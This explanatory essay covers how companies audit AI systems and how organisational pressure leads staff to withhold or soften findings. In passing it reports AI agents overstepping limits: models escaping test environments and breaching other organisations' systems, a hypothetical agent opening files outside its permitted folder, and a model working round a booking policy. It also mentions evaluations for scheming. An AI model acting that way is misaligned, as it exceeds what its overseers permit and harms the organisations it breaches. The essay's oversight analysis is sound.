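# Internal audit of a company's AI system by non-specialist managers, and how organisational pressure shapes what is reported

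## What an internal audit of an AI system is and who takes part

An internal audit is a check of a company's risk controls by staff who are independent of the managers they check and who report to the board of directors. Banks and listed companies have used internal audits for decades, but most of the leading AI companies are only now starting to. Companies that build AI systems, or products on top of them, test those systems before release and monitor them afterwards. Engineers run the tests, and managers decide what to do about the results. Most of these managers are not specialists, so they must act on technical reports that they could not have produced or reproduced.

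### Evaluations, test harnesses and logs

An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. In the simplest kind, an engineer gives the system an input, and a program or a person grades the output. Much current testing concerns agents, which are AI systems that work through a task in many steps, calling software tools, changing files and adjusting to what they find. Each attempt at a test task is a run, which *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, calls a trial. Engineers repeat the same task many times because an agent that passes on one run may fail on the next. The guide calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75 per cent of single runs will get through three runs without a failure only about 42 per cent of the time.

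The test harness is the software that runs an evaluation. It gives the agent its instructions and tools, records what the agent does, and scores the result. The log is the record of a single run, including the agent's outputs, its tool calls and any reasoning it wrote down. A log can be wrong about what happened. In an example from Anthropic, a booking agent's log ends with the words "Your flight has been booked", but success depends on whether the airline's database holds a reservation. Faulty logging software can also record an action that the agent never took.

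A finding is a test result or observation that bears on whether the AI system is safe. Findings are often undramatic, such as an odd line in a log that an engineer notices while looking for something else. A finding may not affect the system's score, because a grader checks only what its designers thought to check. An agent can therefore get full marks even if it did something nobody wanted while completing its task.

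Scores can mislead in the opposite direction too. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed the test as written on one flight-booking problem because it had found a loophole in the booking policy that left the user better off. That result is good for the customer, but it also shows the policy's author that the agent looks for ways round the policy. Other failures are tooling errors, in which a fault in the harness, the test task, the configuration or the logging produces a misleading result. In one coding benchmark, for example, some tasks told the agent to write a script without saying where to save it, and the grader then looked for it in one particular place.

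### Internal audit and management review

Schuett (2023), in *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, distinguishes two senses of "internal audit". In the loose sense, it is any audit done by a company's own staff rather than an outside firm. In the professional sense, it is a permanent team led by a chief audit executive, who reports to the board's audit committee. Senior management cannot interfere with the team's work. The team continually assesses how well the company manages its risks and reports weaknesses to the board.

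Much of what AI companies might loosely call internal audit is management review, in which the managers responsible for a system order the check and judge its result. For example, a head of research who asks a colleague from another team to look over a new model's evaluation is ordering a management review, even if the colleague is able and honest. Such reviews are legitimate, quick and close to the technical detail, and most findings will never get any other check. Their weakness is that the person who judges the result also has a stake in it.

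Internal auditors do not have to repeat the engineers' tests. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, sort the possible work into three levels. At the model level, auditors check whether the evaluations reflect how the model behaves. At the system level, they check whether the surrounding access controls, logging and monitoring work in daily operation. At the governance level, they ask who has to be told about a problem and who can override a decision to stop. Gomez, Buick and colleagues judge that model-level work gives the most direct view of dangerous capabilities, but needs scarce specialists and goes out of date fastest, while governance work is cheapest and lasts longest. These are reasoned judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest that people who are not machine-learning researchers can do a good part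 of an audit.

The standard picture of who does what comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the professional association. IIA's *The Three Lines Model* describes a scheme that the institute released in July 2020 as a revision of an older one, the Three Lines of Defense. It assigns three roles beneath a governing body, usually a board:

- The first line is the people who run the work and deliver the product. They are responsible for managing its risks.
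- The second line is the people who oversee that risk: compliance, security and quality staff, or a chief risk officer. They support the first line, monitor it and challenge it.
- The third line is internal audit, which examines how well both of the others do their jobs and reports to management and the board.

The important boundary is between the second line and the third, because the first and second both belong to management. A chief risk officer may gain some independence by reporting directly to the board, but anyone who sets risk limits or writes the policy is still doing management's work, or "in the kitchen making sausages", in the IIA's phrase. Internal auditors stay out of that work. If they do take over running a control, somebody else has to audit it, because nobody can hold a management job and be independent of management at the same time. The lines are roles, not departments,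 so one person in a small company may well fill both of the first two.

The IIA represents internal auditors, so it has an interest in internal audit being seen as valuable. Schuett, who also argues for internal audit, concedes that there is little empirical evidence for the benefits he lists.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives examples of who can hold each role in an AI company. The head of research or head of product owns the risk. A chief risk officer, or a vice president in charge of the company's safety framework, monitors it and must not also run research or product development. A chief audit executive or head of internal audit gives a board committee assurance, meaning an evidence-backed opinion on whether the controls are adequate. The committee oversees the whole arrangement. Smaller companies may follow a simpler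 version.

In 2023 Schuett found no public sign that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic had filled the third role with an internal audit team. Two years later Gomez and colleagues found that checks on AI companies still mostly covered narrow technical questions, such as what a given model can do in a cyberattack. They saw little evidence that anyone was giving assurance about governance across a whole company. On September 29, 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed to have internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor and an independent board committee that hears from all of them. This structure clearly resembles the Three Lines Model. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*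 (2026) reported that in early December the signatories undertook to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, 2026, and that the board committees aimed to meet by the end of January 2027. No law requires them to do this. Whether such a team amounts to internal audit in the professional sense depends on its design, above all on whom it answers to.

### The path of a finding

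Most findings come from staff who are not auditors. Escalation means passing a finding to someone with the authority to stop or change the work. A finding usually goes from an engineer to a team lead, then to an executive, and in serious cases to a committee of the board.

The engineer knows the most. She has the log open, knows which parts of the harness are unreliable, and remembers the runs that somebody threw out last week. She wants to get the answer right and to avoid raising a false alarm in front of her colleagues. She has almost no authority over the release, but nobody else knows about the finding until she mentions it, so her choice to speak or wait comes before every other decision.

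The team lead has usually read a message about the finding and perhaps a few of the logs. He is technical enough to question the finding, and he is also responsible for the schedule. He can have the test rerun or assign someone to the problem for a week, but he generally cannot move the release date. He decides whether to report the finding to his superiors and how to word it.

The finding may be two lines in a longer update by the time it reaches an executive, such as the head of research or product. Unlike the engineer, the executive knows what the company has promised to customers, what a delay would cost and what the lawyers are worried about. She can delay the release, narrow it or go ahead. She may also have a personal interest in going ahead. Schuett gives the example of a head of research whose career would benefit from a release and who plays down its risks to the board.

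The board committee has the most authority but the least first-hand knowledge. It can press the executives, and the full board can replace the chief executive. Its members want the company to do well and want to hear about serious risks before the press reports them. But as the IIA points out, board members commonly meet a few times a year, have other jobs, and depend on management for information. An internal audit team gives them a second source. In Schuett's account, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risk is, and the chief audit executive tells it how far to trust that report.

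Large AI companies add safety reviews at different stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before public release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions from these reviews, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Because this further scrutiny is optional, someone lower down has to judge which decisions need it.

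### Why the managers are usually non-specialists

Some of the executives and directors should be machine-learning engineers, but not all of them need to be. Christiano (2026), a well-known AI safety researcher, announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he was joining that same Safety and Security Committee in the hope of providing expertise. Most executives and directors don't have his technical background, for ordinary reasons.

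A release decision draws on security, law, finance and customer commitments as well as test results, and nobody is expert in all of them. Specialists' expertise is also narrow, so a researcher who designs tests for biological risk may be little better placed than a lawyer to judge whether a file-access log is trustworthy. An executive with the skill to rerun an evaluation would seldom have the week it takes. The IIA treats these limits as a normal part of running an organisation, where operations are hard to understand in full and those who govern cannot see everything that managers do.

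A manager's lack of technical training is not in itself a fault. Judges can rule on medical evidence without being doctors because court procedure gives them opposing experts, cross-examination and a record. A non-specialist manager who has a deadline and an interest in the answer, and who hears about a finding from only one person, has none of these safeguards. A better grasp of machine learning would only partly make up for their absence.

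### A hypothetical example: 6 runs in 400

Suppose a company has built an AI agent that is only permitted to work on files inside one folder. Engineers test the agent in 400 runs, and in 6 of them the log shows it opening files outside the folder. The company plans to release the agent in two weeks. The team lead suspects a fault in the logger, the part of the test harness that writes the log.

Six in 400 is 1.5 per cent. If that is the true rate and the runs are independent, a team that stopped after 50 runs would have had a 47 per cent chance of never seeing the agent leave its folder. If the rate held after release, an agent handling 10,000 tasks a day would leave its folder about 150 times a day.

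The team lead may be right that the logger is at fault. Loggers do fail, and one that recorded the wrong file path would produce this pattern even if the agent never left its folder. His explanation also keeps the release date, but that doesn't show whether it is true. The engineer who found the 6 runs cannot stop the release, the executive who can stop it has not heard about them, and the board committee may not meet again until customers have the agent.

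Infosecurity Magazine reports four real cases of this general type, in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. After OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as alleging 80 incidents of lost control and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. No court has yet tested these allegations. Like the 6 runs, they concern the conditions under which such a finding reaches someone who can act on it, intact and in time.

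## Setting up the audit: mandate, independence and skills

Internal auditors can bring a finding to the board only if the company has given them the right to look for it. The company defines that right in advance by deciding who commissions the audit, who may narrow its scope, who the auditors are, whom they report to, how often they work and which records they may open. One bad choice can undo the others. For example, an auditor who reports to the board but may not read the logs can confirm that the company has a policy about logs, but can't check them to see whether the company follows it.

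### Schuett's case for a permanent team

Schuett wrote for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. He argues that a permanent audit team would find weak risk practices before anyone gets hurt, and would inform directors about risks without going through executives with something to gain. It would also make the company look more responsible. If a user sued over harm, executives who had followed established practice could more easily show they had met their duty of care.

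Schuett's last argument concerns whistleblowers. He imagines an engineer who becomes convinced that a model shows early signs of seeking power, while the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire her if she speaks up. Internal auditors are outside the lead's chain of command but inside the company, so she could go to them without leaking anything sensitive. Schuett acknowledges that receiving such reports is not a typical job for internal auditors.

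Schuett acknowledges that auditors cost money, can delay releases and take up the time of senior people, some of whom will resist if they fear for their own work. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of the assessment methods. Repeating the assessment could then have added weeks or months. He would welcome such a delay, partly because rushed releases are expensive. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. He also warns that an audit's value depends on whether the auditors are able and willing to find problems, and that no audit team will be enough by itself.

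There is little evidence that internal audit works in AI companies. Studies from other industries have linked it to better financial results, stronger controls and less fraud, but Schuett points out that he is not claiming these benefits and that they might not carry over to AI companies. He also cites a survey of 51 experts from AI labs, universities and civil society, in which 86 per cent agreed that these companies should have an internal audit team, but this measures approval rather than results. The remaining argument is about incentives, since a board shouldn't rely only on people who gain from a release to tell it about the risks. This is a good argument, but it gives no reason to expect much from a team with a poor mandate or too little skill.

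### Who commissions the audit and who can narrow it

In a professional internal audit, the chief audit executive proposes a plan, usually for the next twelve months, and the board approves it. According to Gomez and colleagues, auditors develop the plan by listing the company's main risks and scoring them. For each serious risk, they trace the steps that would lead to harm and identify where a control should interrupt them. Each of those points is a candidate for audit. If the risk is that outsiders use a model for a catastrophic cyberattack, the candidates include the evaluation that should detect the capability, the filter on the model's outputs, the monitoring after release, the incident response team and the release decision.

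Their sample plan allots 100 days to the evaluation, 100 to the filter and 80 to incident response. The numbers are illustrative, but 280 days is more than one auditor works in a year, so any real plan will leave things out. It matters a great deal that the board, not the head of product, makes the final decision on what to omit.

The wording of the question matters as much. Take the hypothetical agent whose logs show it opening files outside its folder in 6 of 400 runs. If the head of product asks a reviewer whether the logger is reliable, he will test the logger and may correctly report that it has faults. If she asks him for reasons to be confident in the agent, he will list them. He could answer either question honestly without finding out whether the agent left its folder. A better mandate starts from the claim the company is relying on, here that the agent stays inside its folder, and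 asks the auditor for the evidence for and against it.

An audit charter sets out the team's general responsibilities, scope, authority and reporting lines. Schuett accepts limiting a particular audit to one model, one policy or one kind of risk, but he advises against limiting the whole team in that way, which is very uncommon. An executive who cannot change the charter may still restrict an audit by withholding documents or keeping auditors out of meetings. Schuett proposes letting the auditors report any refusal to the board, which can take it up with senior management.

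Companies may also narrow an audit's scope to save money. A company in a hurry will be tempted to audit only its governance, because this mostly involves interviews, document reviews and walking through procedures, which are cheap and hardly disturb a release. Gomez and colleagues show the danger with a non-AI case. The credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and written procedures for handling incidents, which could have satisfied an auditor who read only the paperwork, but it failed to patch known vulnerabilities, and attackers exploited them in 2017.

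Auditing the surrounding systems would be more likely to expose a failure of that kind, and it needs fewer AI specialists because ordinary IT and security auditing methods transfer well. It can establish whether the company would notice someone getting past a model's safeguards, but not how often people succeed. Measuring that requires tests of the model itself, which disrupt a release more than any other audit work. Gomez and colleagues point out that many developers already let outsiders evaluate their models before release, so many of the necessary arrangements are already in place. They see most value in combining all three levels and scheduling them to avoid the busiest points in a release.

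The 6 runs would need a fairly modest combination of skills. One auditor checks whether the company has a rule about who must be told of such a finding, another tests the logger against a known sequence of file openings, and someone with the right technical skills reruns the agent with a second, independent record of the files it opens.

### Whom the auditors report to

Gomez and colleagues draw on the internal audit profession's rules, the IIA's 2024 Global Internal Audit Standards, and on guidance for banks from the Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors. They add two protections for an in-house team's independence, beyond its direct line to the board. The team is separate from the product and safety teams, and its members have no incentives tied to developing or deploying models.

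The auditors are separate from safety staff, even though both groups want the same thing, because safety staff design and run many of the controls that the auditors have to judge. The rule on incentives is probably the hardest for an AI company to follow. An auditor who holds shares in the company benefits from a successful release much as the head of product does, even if her bonus doesn't depend on it.

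Under Schuett's scheme, auditors also keep senior management informed. If the chief audit executive concludes that management has accepted too much risk, she raises it with them first and, if that does not settle the matter, must take it to the board. This obligation gives her some protection, because she can tell an angry colleague that she had no choice.

Schuett wants audit reports to be short and free of jargon, and to cover the audit's objectives and scope, the main findings, and recommendations or an overall opinion. Auditors should also report which controls work well and which the company could drop, and correct their own earlier mistakes. Directors who have seen the auditors clear some practices have more reason to listen when the auditors object to one.

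A non-specialist board cannot easily tell whether its auditors are any good, and it has the same problem with engineers. Schuett suggests reviewing the audit team regularly, for example by its own members every year and by outsiders every two or three years. These reviews give the directors a second opinion on the auditors.

### Who does the work

Schuett wants auditors who understand how companies develop and deploy advanced models, know how to audit, and hold no other role in the company, but he doubts that any candidate has all the qualities he lists. He thinks deep AI expertise matters less for the head of the team than audit experience and a willingness to have difficult conversations with executives. He suggests that most labs start with two full-time auditors and a chief audit executive, and grow to three to five auditors over two years. A team that small, in a company that may be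 training several models at once, will often lack a skill that a particular audit needs. To fill such gaps, the company can hire people, borrow its own engineers or bring in outside specialists.

Hiring gives the most lasting result, but recruitment and training take time. Permanent staff learn how teams really work and can check a year later whether anyone fixed the problems they found. Schuett recommends hiring both experienced auditors from other industries, who can learn about AI, and AI governance specialists, who can learn auditing. Auditors who are used to worrying about lawsuits and bad publicity may not appreciate how much is at stake. The specialists may be easier to find, but they may not learn auditing fast enough and may misjudge what is politically possible inside a company.

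Borrowing an engineer from another team is faster. She already knows the tools and works inside the company's security arrangements, so she could start on the logger tomorrow. But she may have helped to build the control she is now checking. Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period before someone can audit her own former work. This doesn't address the fact that she will soon return to the colleagues and managers whose work she has judged. A company can reduce the strain on her by having her run the tests and explain the logs while a permanent auditor writes and signs the conclusion.

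Outside specialists bring skills the company lacks and experience of other organisations' practices, and people outside the company tend to trust their conclusions more. However, they know less about how the company works in practice, and they need access to information it may not want to share. A firm that also sells the company consulting or software has a reason to keep it happy. Even so, outsourcing can be a sensible start. In an example from outside AI, the British bank Monzo outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with an outside provider, and had moved most of it in-house by 2024.

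Gomez and colleagues prefer co-sourcing, in which the company employs its own chief audit executive, who sets the plan and brings in specialists for particular audits. This takes some coordination, because both sides must be clear about who is responsible for a finding and who checks that it has been fixed. It also lets the company decide how much each outsider sees. When METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's analysis of sabotage risk, it relied mainly on the company's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and did not directly inspect the sensitive evidence behind them. This kept the evidence confidential, but METR's conclusions depended heavily on the accuracy of the answers.

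The mixture looks right for most companies, but a finding that turns up two weeks before a release leaves no time to recruit an auditor or negotiate a contract. Only a borrowed engineer, or a specialist the company has already engaged, can help at that point.

### How often the audit runs

Audit plans and completed audits both go out of date. Gomez and colleagues report that the IIA's Standards require auditors to redo the risk assessment behind the plan at least once a year, and that the accompanying guidance recommends a quarterly review. Revising a plan takes little beyond the chief audit executive's time, so Gomez and colleagues treat a yearly plan with periodic updates as the minimum for a frontier AI company.

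Carrying out the audits costs much more. The IIA sets no fixed interval, but across industries auditors typically review high-risk areas every year, moderate ones every one to two years and low-risk ones every two to three. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit of the release process would happen only about once every three releases.

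Auditing more often would place more demands on the engineers under review, many of whom are also responsible for safety, because every audit involves interviews, document requests and follow-up. Gomez and colleagues would keep annual audits for governance and stable systems, and use quarterly or half-yearly audits where something has gone wrong or a model's abilities have jumped unexpectedly. When something unexpected happens, they suggest a rapid review, which takes six to eight weeks and gives less certainty than a full audit.

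Six weeks is still too long for a company that plans to release its agent in two weeks. Unless someone postpones the release, the auditors cannot determine in time whether the 6 runs were real. They can usefully check much earlier that an engineer with such a finding knows whom to tell, and that that person has the authority to delay the release.

Continuous auditing, the fastest option, uses software to test the controls all the time and alert the auditors when one fails, such as when an agent opens a file it shouldn't. This spares engineers repeated requests for evidence, but the software is expensive to build and requires digital skills that audit teams often lack. It also needs auditing itself, because if it takes data from a faulty logger, it will quickly reproduce the logger's mistakes.

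### What records the auditors can see

Under the IIA's Standards, internal auditors should have unrestricted access to the data, records, systems and people they need. AI companies have a real reason to hesitate, because anyone who copies a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work) can run it without the company's safeguards. Some executives will also use security as an excuse to hide embarrassing records, and a board may find it hard to tell whether a security concern is genuine.

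Gomez and colleagues sort records into four kinds according to what each can prove. Organisation charts, policies and board minutes show what the company intends. Written procedures and system documentation show whether it has designed its controls sensibly. Interviews, incident records and internal messages show what people do in practice. Logs, test results, code and, in some cases, the weights show what the software and the model do. Boeing, another non-AI case, had documented procedures for the 737 MAX, for example, but audits of its operations found that staff systematically failed to follow them.

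Restricted access therefore limits what an auditor can honestly conclude. Auditors distinguish reasonable assurance, which needs enough evidence to support a firm opinion, from limited assurance, which rests on less. If a company withholds its technical records, Gomez and colleagues want the auditors to give only limited assurance and to explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions. A manager who cannot assess the technical work can still look for the phrase "limited assurance" and ask which records the auditors did not get.

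Companies can usually give auditors partial access to sensitive records. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, time-limited access to some of the written reasoning of its models o3 and o4-mini. Apollo examined it for signs of scheming, in which a model pursues aims that it conceals from its developers. Other companies could have auditors read records in a secure room, or set tiers of access so that only the chief audit executive sees the most sensitive material. Giving in-house auditors access is easier because the records never leave the company.

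None of this helps if the records no longer exist. Gomez and colleagues give an illustrative audit finding in which routine deletion had removed key parts of conversations before anyone could investigate an incident. They suggest keeping flagged sessions for longer, for example 90 days. In the hypothetical case, the company should keep the 6 suspicious logs, a good sample of the other 394 and the exact version of the logger that produced them. Without the ordinary runs and the old logger, nobody could later test the team lead's explanation.

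### The White House Accord

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to set up something of this kind. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* gives the wording of the one-page text's four layers. The companies met administration officials on December 3 and set dates, according to a White House statement cited in a Reuters report in *The Standard*, a Hong Kong newspaper.

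| Layer | What the companies agreed in September | What they agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, around areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process for putting the controls in place by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards for them by January 31, 2027 |
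| Internal team | Ensure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that any problems get fixed | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | Hire the auditor by December 31, 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee and receive reports from the teams that run the controls and from internal and external auditors, and ensure that problems get fixed | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 to review compliance with the accord |

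The accord does little to hold companies to its commitments. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, notes that it says only that companies "should" adopt the four layers, although the signatories also state in it that they are committed to doing so. Trump called the accord "morally binding". National Law Review points out that it creates no penalties and gives no agency the job of supervising compliance.

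The deadlines are in an awkward order, because the companies are to form their teams and hire their auditors a month before they have to finish the minimum standards for the controls. What those controls must cover is also unsettled. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the news site Semafor, noted after the December meeting that the "critical areas" for monitoring had still not been fully defined. A new team could therefore spend its first weeks not knowing what to check, and the managers whose work it will check could decide that for it. A board committee could prevent this by approving the team's scope itself, preferably in December rather than at the end of January.

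Lawyers have read the second layer in different ways. National Law Review describes a team that determines whether the controls work and whether someone is fixing the problems. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes one that also fixes the problems itself. A team that does so cannot be an internal audit in the professional sense, because auditors cannot audit a control they have repaired. Crowell & Moring also observe that many AI developers already have internal safety teams. The easiest way to meet the December deadline is to rename one of those teams, but the people who run the controls would then also be checking them.

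The fourth layer is closer to the profession's model, because the board committee receives reports from the auditors as well as from the teams that run the controls. However, National Law Review notes that the accord does not specify what the committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem, and that it sets no qualifications or independence standards for the external auditor. The four layers also do not settle who appoints the head of the internal team, who can dismiss her, or whether she may meet the committee without executives present. Each company can answer these questions in its own audit charter, and the directors on the new committees are entitled to see that charter before they rely on the team's reports.

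## Getting findings reported without softening

Even with a sound charter and capable auditors, a board committee may learn only what someone chooses to pass on. In the hypothetical case of the agent that may have left its folder, one engineer has read the logs closely. She can report the 6 runs as she found them, describe them in milder words, or leave them out until she knows more. Researchers have studied this choice most closely in ordinary, non-AI software projects, where executives also rely on reports from technical staff that they usually cannot check.

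### Why people keep bad news to themselves

Psychologists call the reluctance to pass on bad news the mum effect. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser coined the term in 1970, when they found that people relayed good news to a stranger more readily than bad news. Participants had no boss to fear, so the reluctance seems to come partly from discomfort. At work, people also have reason to hold back because the listener can often affect their pay and prospects.

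*The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes withholding from misrepresentation. Withholding means deliberately leaving out relevant facts, as the engineer would if she dropped the 6 runs from her weekly update. Misrepresentation means misstating the condition of the work, or the size or cause of a problem. If she writes "some noise in the file-access logs" before anyone has tested the logger, she is misrepresenting the finding, even if she half believes it. Softening like this can do more harm than silence, because a manager who has read the mild sentence thinks he already knows about the problem.

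In 2000 the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that silence can spread through a whole organisation. *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects* (Park, 2007) summarises their theory of organisational silence and tests part of it. In their theory, managers who believe that employees are self-interested and poorly informed make decisions without them, set up no formal channels for criticism, seldom ask for it and react badly when they get it. Employees come to share the beliefs that speaking up is dangerous and not worth the effort. Morrison and Milliken call this a climate of silence.

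Some evidence suggests that such beliefs are common. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* cites a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29 per cent of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly. In the same article, Morrison and Milliken report that 85 per cent of the working MBA students they interviewed had at some point felt unable to raise a concern at work. The Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication* puts what appears to be the same sample at 40 people. The 85 per cent includes anyone who had ever kept quiet about anything, so it does not measure how often serious safety problems go unreported.

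*An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) quotes a man in information systems who raised a concern about some policies. Someone told him to shut up and that he was becoming a troublemaker. He dropped the matter because he could not afford to risk his job. "This has made me go into a detached mode, making me a 'yes man'," he said.

Amy Edmondson has studied the opposite condition, psychological safety, which is a team's shared belief that its members can safely take risks with one another, such as admitting a mistake. In a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, she found that teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from their work, including discussing errors. In earlier research in hospitals, she had found that better-led nursing teams recorded more medication errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to report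 them. A manager who compares evaluation teams by counting their findings could therefore draw the wrong conclusion, since a team that has reported nothing for six months may have a safe model or may be afraid to tell its boss about problems.

### Experiments on troubled software projects

Most experiments in this field ask participants to imagine working on a failing project and rate their willingness to tell someone. Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001), in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, varied how much damage the project's failure would do and whether anyone had done something wrong. In their model, a person first decides that someone ought to report the problem, then that she is responsible for reporting it, and then becomes willing to do so. According to Park, the model explained 24 per cent of the variation in willingness.

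Petter, Randolph and colleagues (2016), in *The Trouble with Troubled Projects*, repeated the experiment almost exactly and got partly different results. Participants who felt more responsible for reporting were more reluctant to report to someone in their own chain of command. Wrongdoing made no significant difference to how responsible they felt. Petter and colleagues suggest that company scandals and new laws since the original experiment may have affected people's responses. If the chain-of-command result is right, appealing to the engineer's conscience may not be enough to get a finding to her team lead, and she will need someone else to report it to.

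Park, Im and Keil (2008), in *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*, studied the roles of blame and time in reporting problems. They recruited 192 students and kept 159 after dropping those who had misunderstood the scenario or left the questionnaire unfinished. Each student imagined being on a team that had found a serious problem in one part of its software. An outside supplier had written the faulty part in half of the scenarios, and the student was responsible for it in the rest. Delivery was either one month or twelve months away.

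The students were more willing to report a problem when the supplier was to blame. Park measures this effect with standardised path coefficients, which show how many standard deviations one answer changes when another changes by one standard deviation and the rest of the model is held constant. Supplier blame had a coefficient of 0.35 on the belief that someone ought to report the problem and a further direct coefficient of 0.16 on willingness to report it. Time pressure had a coefficient of 0.22 on the belief and affected willingness only indirectly. An engineer who wrote the agent's folder restriction herself may therefore hesitate longer to report a problem with it than one whose company bought it.

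The short deadline made the defect more urgent for the students, who had no bonus that depended on delivery. An AI company's release date also gives people a reason to hope that the defect is not real, so the result for time pressure does not show that deadlines generally make people more candid.

Park tested Morrison and Milliken's theory in a separate experiment, published as *Organizational Silence and Whistle-Blowing on IT Projects* (Park and Keil, 2009). He recruited 310 students and kept 250 in the analysis. He asked them to imagine finding a small bug in a contractor's part of the software. Park varied whether the project manager welcomed bad news or rejected it, whether the company had formal channels for reporting concerns and involved staff in decisions, and whether its top managers resembled the student in ethnicity, age and gender.

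The manager's behaviour had by far the largest effect on the climate of silence, with a coefficient of 0.48, compared with 0.18 for differences between the student and top management and 0.14 for the company's structures and policies. The climate of silence in turn had a coefficient of −0.56 on willingness to report. This last figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because Park measured the climate by asking whether reporting this particular bug would be worth the effort, whether it could harm the student's career and how management would react, which is close to asking whether the student would report it. The 0.48 is stronger evidence because Park assigned the managers' behaviour at random.

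All of these experiments measure what people say they would do. Park acknowledges that the students might not act as they indicated, and *Bridging the Chasm Between Intentions and Behaviors*, a later paper on whistleblowing inside companies, describes a deep gap between what people intend and what they do. Participants' careers are not at risk, so the experiments probably overstate how often people would speak up. They are more useful for comparing conditions, such as a welcoming manager and a hostile one.

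### What happens in real projects

The best-known figure about real projects, from work by Snow, Keil and Wallace, is that software project managers bias 60 per cent of their status reports. Accounts of how the researchers arrived at it differ. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, they reviewed the records of 56 experienced project managers. Keil and colleagues describe a simulation model based on the opinions of a few risk experts and a sample of 56 project managers, and apply the figure only to high-risk projects. In the second account, which is more detailed and more cautious, the figure is an estimate, not a count of reports checked against the facts.

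In both accounts, optimistic bias is at least about twice as common as pessimistic bias. So if 60 per cent of reports are biased, roughly 40 per cent are too optimistic and 20 per cent too pessimistic. An executive therefore cannot correct for bias by assuming that everything is a little worse than reported.

Other researchers have asked project staff about their own behaviour. In a survey of about 250 team members on state government projects, described in MIT Sloan Management Review, people with higher career ambitions or a taste for risk were more likely to misreport. Misreporting was less likely in units that followed rules and professional codes than in units where self-interest was normal. *Biased project status reports*, a survey of 91 information systems professionals in government agencies, linked biased reporting to a lack of controls and to large and important projects, a description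 that fits most frontier model releases.

Powerful sponsors can make the problem worse. Companies often put a senior executive in charge of a major project to protect its budget. But project managers told researchers that the executive's power over their careers strongly affected whether they made their reports more optimistic. They were also less willing to be truthful about a project that was a senior manager's "brainchild". One interviewee said that telling an executive vice president to cancel a project he had championed for years would probably be "career suicide". A board committee that wants candour may not get it if the finding has to pass through the executive who sponsors the model.

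People who work on AI describe similar pressures in interviews. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners. Many described companies that dealt with harms only after outside pressure and rewarded staff by measures that ignored work on those harms. In *It's about power* (2023), David Gray Widder and colleagues collected the ethical concerns of 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees in software. These concerns ranged from simple bugs to the existence of a whole industry. Many people had recognised a problem but lacked the power or job security to get it fixed, so training in how to spot problems would not have helped them much. Neither study measured how often findings disappeared, and both came before AI agents were in wide use.

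### What an engineer gains by staying silent

A simple calculation shows why an honest engineer might stay silent. Suppose she earns a bonus of 10 if the product ships and nothing if her report stops it. If she says nothing, the problem comes to light later with probability *p*. In that case she loses the bonus and pays a further cost of 20, perhaps through a damaged reputation. Her expected payoff from silence is

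10(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 10 − 30*p*.

Reporting is worth 0 to the manager, so silence is better for her until the chance of discovery, *p*, exceeds one third. At a 20 per cent chance, silence is worth 4. The company may lose millions if the problem reaches customers, but she doesn't count that loss when she decides.

Softening the finding can serve her better than silence. Suppose she mentions the 6 runs so mildly that the release goes ahead. If the problem later comes out, she can point to that line in her update, and her penalty falls from 20 to 5. Her expected payoff is then 10 − 15*p*, which is higher than for silence at any positive *p* and higher than for a clear report when *p* is below two thirds. A company that wants clear reports should therefore not treat a vague mention as a full defence. It should ask whether the reader could have understood the problem from what she wrote.

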